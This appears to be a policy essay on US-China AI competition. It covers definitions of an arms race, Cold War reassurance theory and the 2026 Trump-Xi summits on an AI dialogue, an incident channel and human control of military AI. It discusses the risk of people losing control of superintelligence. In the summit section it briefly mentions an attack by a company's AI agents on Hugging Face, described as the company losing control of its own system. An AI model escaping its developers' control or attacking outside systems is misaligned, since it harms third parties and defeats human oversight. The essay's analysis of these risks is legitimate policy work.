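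By 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to be used in the war, and the German project stayed small. Allied investigators learned this from captured papers in late 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project because he thought it no longer had a purpose, but almost everyone else stayed. The Americans tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Einstein told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that the Germans would fail.

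The bomb project also shows how people can become less cautious as they get closer to success. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, spending was rising fast and the work was secret. That year Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was extremely unlikely, but some remained uneasy until the test.

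The scientists' fear was reasonable, because in 1939 nobody outside Germany could know how its project would turn out, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. Governments also sometimes underestimate a rival's progress. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought the first Soviet bomb would probably come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

In both cases, Americans learned that the rival was far behind or had given up, and carried on with little change. If the United States discovered next year that China had never been racing to AGI, the data centres, contracts and campaign donations would still exist.

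### Does military AI count as an arms race?

Politicians use the term "arms race" freely. The candidate Andrew Yang said in a Democratic presidential debate that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China" (Foreign Policy, 2019). Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, thinks the term is wrong. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, in which two or more comparable rivals increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of pressure from each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent and possibly as high as 25 per cent.

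Scharre argues that AI fell far short of this. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. He also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon, and that most private investment in it has nothing to do with war.

Wallace's figures are six years old, and not all later figures fit his account. He was writing about military spending as a whole. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, growing by about 31 per cent a year, but AI was still a tiny part of that spending. China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in each of the three years to 2025, faster than Wallace's normal rate but below his threshold. Trump's 2025 budget law gave the American military a large increase of about $150 billion, though much of it was for ships, munitions and missile defence.

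The distinction between commercial and military AI has also weakened. CEPA notes that the leading AI companies are not building weapons, but Hegseth wants their newest models in use throughout the armed forces within weeks of release. Any measure of spending that leaves out these companies will miss most of the AI the military is getting.

There is some evidence of an arms race if the term requires only that each side react to the other. The American Replicator programme was an explicit response to China's advantage in numbers, and China's white paper cited American innovation as a reason to modernise. Neither shows that a particular Chinese programme exists because of a particular American one, or the reverse. On the public evidence, it seems fair to call this a military competition that could become an arms race.

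Scharre thinks the competition, which he prefers to call a security dilemma, carries risks, and he worries most about speed. If one army lets machines decide faster than people can, its rivals may feel forced to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Stock exchanges have had a similar problem with automated trading, which can make prices collapse within minutes. Regulators deal with it through automatic trading halts, but nobody has the authority to stop a war between two states.

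He also fears that militaries will skip tests. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The rush came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, so a real race could be worse. Militaries also tolerate accidents more than most organisations do. Accidents caused nearly a third of American military deaths between 2006 and 2020.

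### Three dangers of racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues look beyond current military AI to a race for superintelligence, and identify three ways it could go badly for the United States. The simplest is that the United States could lose, since at most one country can win and it may not be the one that started the race. This argument won't persuade anyone who thinks China is already racing, because a country that stays out is certain to lose.

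The race could also cause a war. Faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis, so a government might let AI help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control that decision, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would follow such a rule. The Soviet Union built a system called "dead hand" to help it launch a counterattack if its leaders were dead, and a weaker state that feared a surprise attack might want something similar.

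A country might even attack to stop its rival from getting superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. Most leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction, strikes on data centres might not work, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take a similar risk. The dispute over Taiwan adds to the danger, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

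James Fearon doubts that AI could make a disarming first strike possible, for example by finding hidden submarines. He thinks countermeasures would defeat even systems designed by a superintelligence. He may well be right, but a government that wasn't sure of this could still decide to fire early in a crisis.

Rendall and colleagues think the worst danger is that people lose control of AI altogether. A race leaves less time to learn how to control it, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. One careless competitor is also enough to cause the disaster.

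People who want America to win have said much the same. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, both prominent in spreading the idea of an AI race, wrote with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks in 2025 that officials in a race might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves the same way when enmity is high. The warning is more convincing coming from people who have argued for competing hard.

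This danger gives the two governments one strong common interest, because neither gains if the other loses control of a superintelligence. Each therefore has a reason to share what it learns about controlling AI. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing is harder with AI, since a method that makes a model easier to control may also make it more useful as a weapon.

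### The case that faster progress could help

In her 2025 essay *Racing toward clarity*, Cornell political scientist Sarah Kreps argued that faster development of AGI could make relations between the great powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her, among others, for the idea that emotions and mental limits might distort AGI's judgement less than they distort human judgement. Leaders with better advice would then start fewer wars by mistake. AGI could also help governments cooperate by monitoring arms control agreements.

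The argument is worth considering because many of the dangers come from bad information. Better analysis in 1960 would have shown sooner that the Soviet Union was not ahead in missiles. If the riskiest period is the one when nobody knows what AI can do, getting through it quickly could be safer than prolonging it.

But Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that knowing where each side stands helps only if winning the race isn't too decisive. Two governments that discovered they were nearly even, with everything depending on a small lead, would become less careful. Better information also doesn't always change policy. The United States kept building missiles after it had counted the Soviet ones.

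AI advice could also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI improves unevenly, so a system that excels at analysing data may miss something obvious to a person. They cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI that assumed both sides were perfectly rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. An enemy might also manipulate the system. Faster progress would make war less likely only if trustworthy AI advisers were developed before the weapons that make a first strike tempting, and a race gives developers little reason to build them in that order.

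## What the 2026 summits changed and did not change

In an assurance game, a government holds back only if it trusts its rival enough. A leader can therefore make a race less likely by convincing the other side that his intentions aren't hostile, which political scientists call reassurance. Trump and Xi's three meetings in 2026 were friendly, but it is less clear that either man gave the other much reason for trust.

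### What makes a friendly gesture convincing

The political scientist Andrew Kydd set out the standard theory of reassurance in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). A government that wants peace will make friendly gestures, but so will one that plans to take advantage of its rival once the rival relaxes. A gesture is therefore persuasive only if a hostile government would lose too much by making it.

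Kydd applied this to the end of the Cold War. In 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration dismissed the offer, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and lost little by stopping. In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut his armed forces by 500,000 men and pull thousands of tanks out of Eastern Europe. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks. After he let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989, most Western leaders believed him.

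Suppose, with invented numbers, that American officials think China is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. Either kind of China would give a visiting president a splendid welcome, so the welcome shouldn't change the officials' minds. But suppose a friendly China would let American inspectors into its largest data centres 60 per cent of the time, and a hostile one 20 per cent. Of 100 possible Chinas, 30 of the 50 friendly ones and 10 of the 50 hostile ones would let the inspectors in. Three quarters of those 40 are friendly, so if China does let them in, the officials' trust should rise from 50 to 75 per cent. That is enough to justify restraint in the first version of the assurance game, but not once leaders believe that the winner takes everything.

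A hostile government will fake friendliness whenever it stands to gain more from fooling its rival than it gives up by making the gesture. Talk of an AI race makes that gain look larger. If a lead of a few months brought lasting dominance, a government would give up almost anything to trick its rival into slowing down for half a year, so almost any friendly gesture could be fake. Leaders who keep talking about a decisive race therefore make their own friendly gestures harder to believe.

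### Beijing in May and Washington in September

*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May but signed no agreement on them. In September, the chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not being shipped. The May meeting did more for ordinary commerce, because the two governments set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

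The Washington summit produced more on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit and concentrated on setting up a channel for AI incidents. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, writes that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden, but those talks did not lead to regular meetings.

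*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the separate accounts the two governments published after the summit. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange due "in November 2026". Both also announced a channel for incidents, which the Americans called SI incidents and the Chinese called AI incidents.

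The missing definition of an incident matters more than the disagreement over the name. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House didn't say what would count as an incident. At the earlier talks, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. That is narrower, but each government would still decide for itself what threatens its security.

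Michael Kratsios of the White House science office quickly set limits on dialogue, writing that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejecting any "globalist scheme of control". He was probably warning Americans and allied governments as much as Beijing, but he signaled to Chinese officials that they should not expect binding rules.

Agreeing to a communication channel requires almost no sacrifice, so it is weak reassurance by Kydd's test. Using the channel could be much more convincing. If American officials promptly warned Beijing about another attack like the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, they would be admitting that a leading American company had lost control of its own system. A government that only wanted an advantage over China would be reluctant to admit that.

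The channel also has to work when relations are bad. China cancelled several sets of military talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Both governments evidently know about the problem. At the Washington summit they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News.

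### Did the dialogue meet in November?

It is unclear whether the dialogue was held on time. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* treats the November date given by the White House as the date of the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. Bessent seems to have had something similar in mind, since Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he said before the trip that the two sides would advance the dialogue there.

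Bessent also described the purpose of the talks in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, an American non-profit group. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing ways to catch dangerous models would help both countries, whichever is ahead.

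Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen, so the dialogue met its deadline if that conversation counts. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials in November, though they could have met quietly. The Straits Times reports that China's Commerce Ministry did announce that the Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, so officials were willing to publicise progress on trade.

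### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

According to a Xinhua report on the Chinese government's website, Xi said at the 19 November meeting that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

Trump's remarks that week were less clear. At the Asia-Pacific summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but said "we have to watch it", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. Back in Washington on 20 November, he told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails".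 KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

These positions are consistent if Trump objects to global rules but not to a deal between the two leading countries. In that case his position did change, because in September he had wanted to leave AI policy as it was. He also had domestic reasons to sound more careful. An NPR story carried by KJZZ mentions a series of technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and opposition to data centres among voters of both parties.

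Some reports went further than either leader did. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails". The Chinese account does not contain that phrase. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the White House had published no account of the talks by 20 November. There is no good reason to treat "minimum guardrails" as an agreement until one of the governments confirms it in writing.

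Bessent made the most specific claim, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". These standards differ, since the first would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the start of a large operation. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it.

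Even the stricter standard leaves open how much of a decision a machine can make. An officer who approves a list of targets that he has no time to check is involved in the decision, but the machine has made most of it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. Both militaries want faster decisions, which adds to that pressure. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, days after Xi left Washington.

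### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their published accounts, so the evidence for it does not depend on one official's television interview.

| Subject | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
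| Human control of nuclear use (2024) | In writing | In writing |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | In writing | In writing |
| Human control of AI (November 2026) | Bessent's remarks, about military decisions | In writing, about AI in general |
| Guardrails (November 2026) | Trump's remarks | Not in the account of the talks |

The 2024 promise was also easy to make. American policy already required a human decision, and the two leaders set up no inspections. But an easy promise can still be informative when both sides want the same thing, and neither country gains if a computer starts a nuclear war. Bessent made a similar point about the 2026 agreement when he said that keeping a human involved had "nothing to do with competition". He may be right about nuclear launches, but this is less obviously true of ordinary combat, where an army that waits for human approval could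 lose to one that doesn't.

On the afternoon of 19 November, Trump and Xi had a good opportunity to repeat the 2024 promise when they issued a joint declaration with the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. In the fourth point, on nuclear war, the three leaders promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but do not mention AI or who should decide to launch.

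*Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) notes that the three governments published nearly identical versions of the declaration. Its central sentence, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", goes back to Ronald Reagan. Russia had endorsed it in January 2022, along with the United States, China, Britain and France. Seven weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Putin soon began to hint at using nuclear weapons. Putin accepted that the new declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

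### The hug and the chip rule

Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. They hugged. Xi told Trump that his efforts would "go down in history", and Trump called Xi his friend. Zhu Feng, a professor of international relations at Nanjing University, thought this was the friendliest of their meetings that year.

Two days before Trump landed, the Commerce Department issued its rule on shipping advanced chips to third countries and using them remotely. Without it, a Chinese company could go through a Malaysian data centre to rent time on Nvidia chips that it could not buy for use in China.

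The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent, who sat beside Trump in Shenzhen, was therefore both the lead American official on keeping relations with China stable and the head of a department that helped write the restriction.

By Kydd's test, Chinese officials should learn more from the rule than from anything Trump said to Xi, because the rule costs American companies sales and risked spoiling a summit that Trump wanted. A government that cared mainly about pleasing Beijing would have waited a week to issue it. The rule is credible evidence that the United States still means to keep China behind in AI, regardless of how Trump feels about Xi.

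Chinese officials may have judged that the rule came from quarrels in Washington more than from Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Beijing could see divisions within the administration behind the latest restrictions, and so had a reason to stay close to the president. If so, Chinese officials avoided the mistake Jervis described of seeing a rival government as more unified than it is.

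Beijing at first only protested and threatened countermeasures if the two sides couldn't settle the matter. In October 2025, it had responded to an American rule within ten days by announcing its controls on rare earths. This time Xi told Trump, without mentioning chips, that disagreements they couldn't resolve at once "should be managed constructively".

Holding back after a provocation is better evidence of goodwill than a hug, because the government gives up a chance to retaliate. It still doesn't prove much here, since a China that planned to overtake the United States as soon as it could make its own chips would also want to avoid a fight until then.

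The same problem affects the American offer to sell the H200. The offer looks like a concession, but some of Trump's advisers supported it because they wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump said the same day that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, which would have given Chinese companies a reason not to depend on Nvidia.

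### The Nvidia case

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive shortly before the Shenzhen summit, after confirming his relationship with the suspected Chinese spy. She was an executive in the AI chip business, and Mint reports that the American government is investigating her for possible chip smuggling. These are suspicions, and the published reports don't establish that any chips reached China because of the relationship.

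Lawmakers questioned Huang at two hearings, one private and one public, in the week ending 4 December. The Associated Press reported that he did little to ease their concerns. It called him Nvidia's chief executive, although Reuters, Bloomberg and NPR had reported that he had left the post.

Trump played the matter down. He said he hadn't raised it with Xi, and he told reporters that officials considered "any pretty woman that comes from China" to be a spy. Trump had good reason to change the subject even if he didn't care what Xi thought, because he and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, were under attack over their ties to Huang. His silence in Shenzhen may therefore not have been a gesture to Xi, even though he passed up a very good opportunity to attack China and exposed himself to criticism at home.

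The case has also intensified the disagreement within the cabinet. Lutnick favours selling American chips to China, while Bessent is more hawkish. Bessent had publicly criticised Lutnick's department for not blacklisting a company connected to the woman. When reporters asked about the split on 20 November, after the trip, he said everyone was committed to following the president's instructions.

### Friendlier about Xi, unchanged about the race

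At the press conference where he announced joint guardrails, Trump also said that the United States was leading in AI and China was second. He added, "But whoever wins SI wins. Remember that." He had used almost the same sentence, with "AI" in place of "SI", in September, before either of that autumn's summits in the United States or China.

Bessent told CNBC that the AI race, in which "we must stay ahead", was a separate matter from human control of military operations. The distinction is reasonable, since rivals can compete hard and still agree on a few rules. But he then called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence against them was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He was treating Chinese AI as a threat only a day after the leaders had promised to work together on AI risks.

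Most of the softening was personal. Trump and Xi spoke more warmly of each other, but neither Trump nor Bessent became less insistent that one country would win. In the assurance game, the friendly words might raise each side's trust a little, but the talk of winning raises the amount of trust each side needs before it will show restraint. Nobody has measured either effect, and there is no particular reason to expect the gain in trust to be larger.

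Xi's position was easier to hold. He could recommend human control without giving up anything China was known to be planning, and in the official account of the meeting he said nothing about winning. American officials have no more reason to trust his words than he has to trust Trump's. Xi's appeals would deserve more weight if China let outsiders test its leading models or told Washington about a serious failure in one of them.

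### Whether the friendship can last

Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The remark was generous, but it applied only while both men held office. Trump leaves office in January 2029 while Xi faces no term limit, so Chinese planners have to think about Trump's unknown successor.

The friendship between Trump and Xi has broken down before, during Trump's first term. In January 2020 Trump signed a trade deal with China and publicly thanked Xi for his efforts against the coronavirus. By mid-March he was writing about "the Chinese Virus". Both men were still in power, but the pandemic had given Trump a strong reason to blame China.

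Legislatures can also undo what leaders arrange. In 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to normal trade between their countries. Congress then made normal trade depend on whether Soviet citizens could emigrate, and in January 1975 the Soviet Union cancelled the agreement. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 to abolish a class of nuclear missiles, which the Senate approved by 93 votes to 5, lasted until 2019. Inspectors watched both sides destroy the missiles, and the treaty, unlike the two leaders' friendship, bound later presidents.

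Trump and Xi have produced nothing like that on AI. The dialogue and the incident channel are the most durable results of the year, because officials can keep them going after the leaders lose interest. But a future president could drop them without breaking a law or asking Congress.

Chinese scholars disagree about how much the November elections matter. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that Trump's conduct in Shenzhen showed the elections had not altered his basic approach to China. That may be true of Trump, but the new Congress had not yet met. Zhu, who was less hopeful, told Bloomberg that summits would not change America's decision to compete with China, and that the Nvidia scandal could still cause a major escalation.

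William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, expects Democrats to press for stricter controls on advanced chips, and he thinks both presidents wanted to strengthen their personal ties first. The Straits Times reported that lawmakers were also close to a deal on banning Chinese cars. Americans' opinion of China is slowly improving, which might make some lawmakers less eager to look tough, though the Nvidia case gives them a reason to.

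A fourth meeting is planned for the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would come, according to *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper AiF. The United States, which is hosting the summit, has already asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any agreement on guardrails will probably have to come from the two leaders' private talks. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January, about a week after the new Congress takes office.
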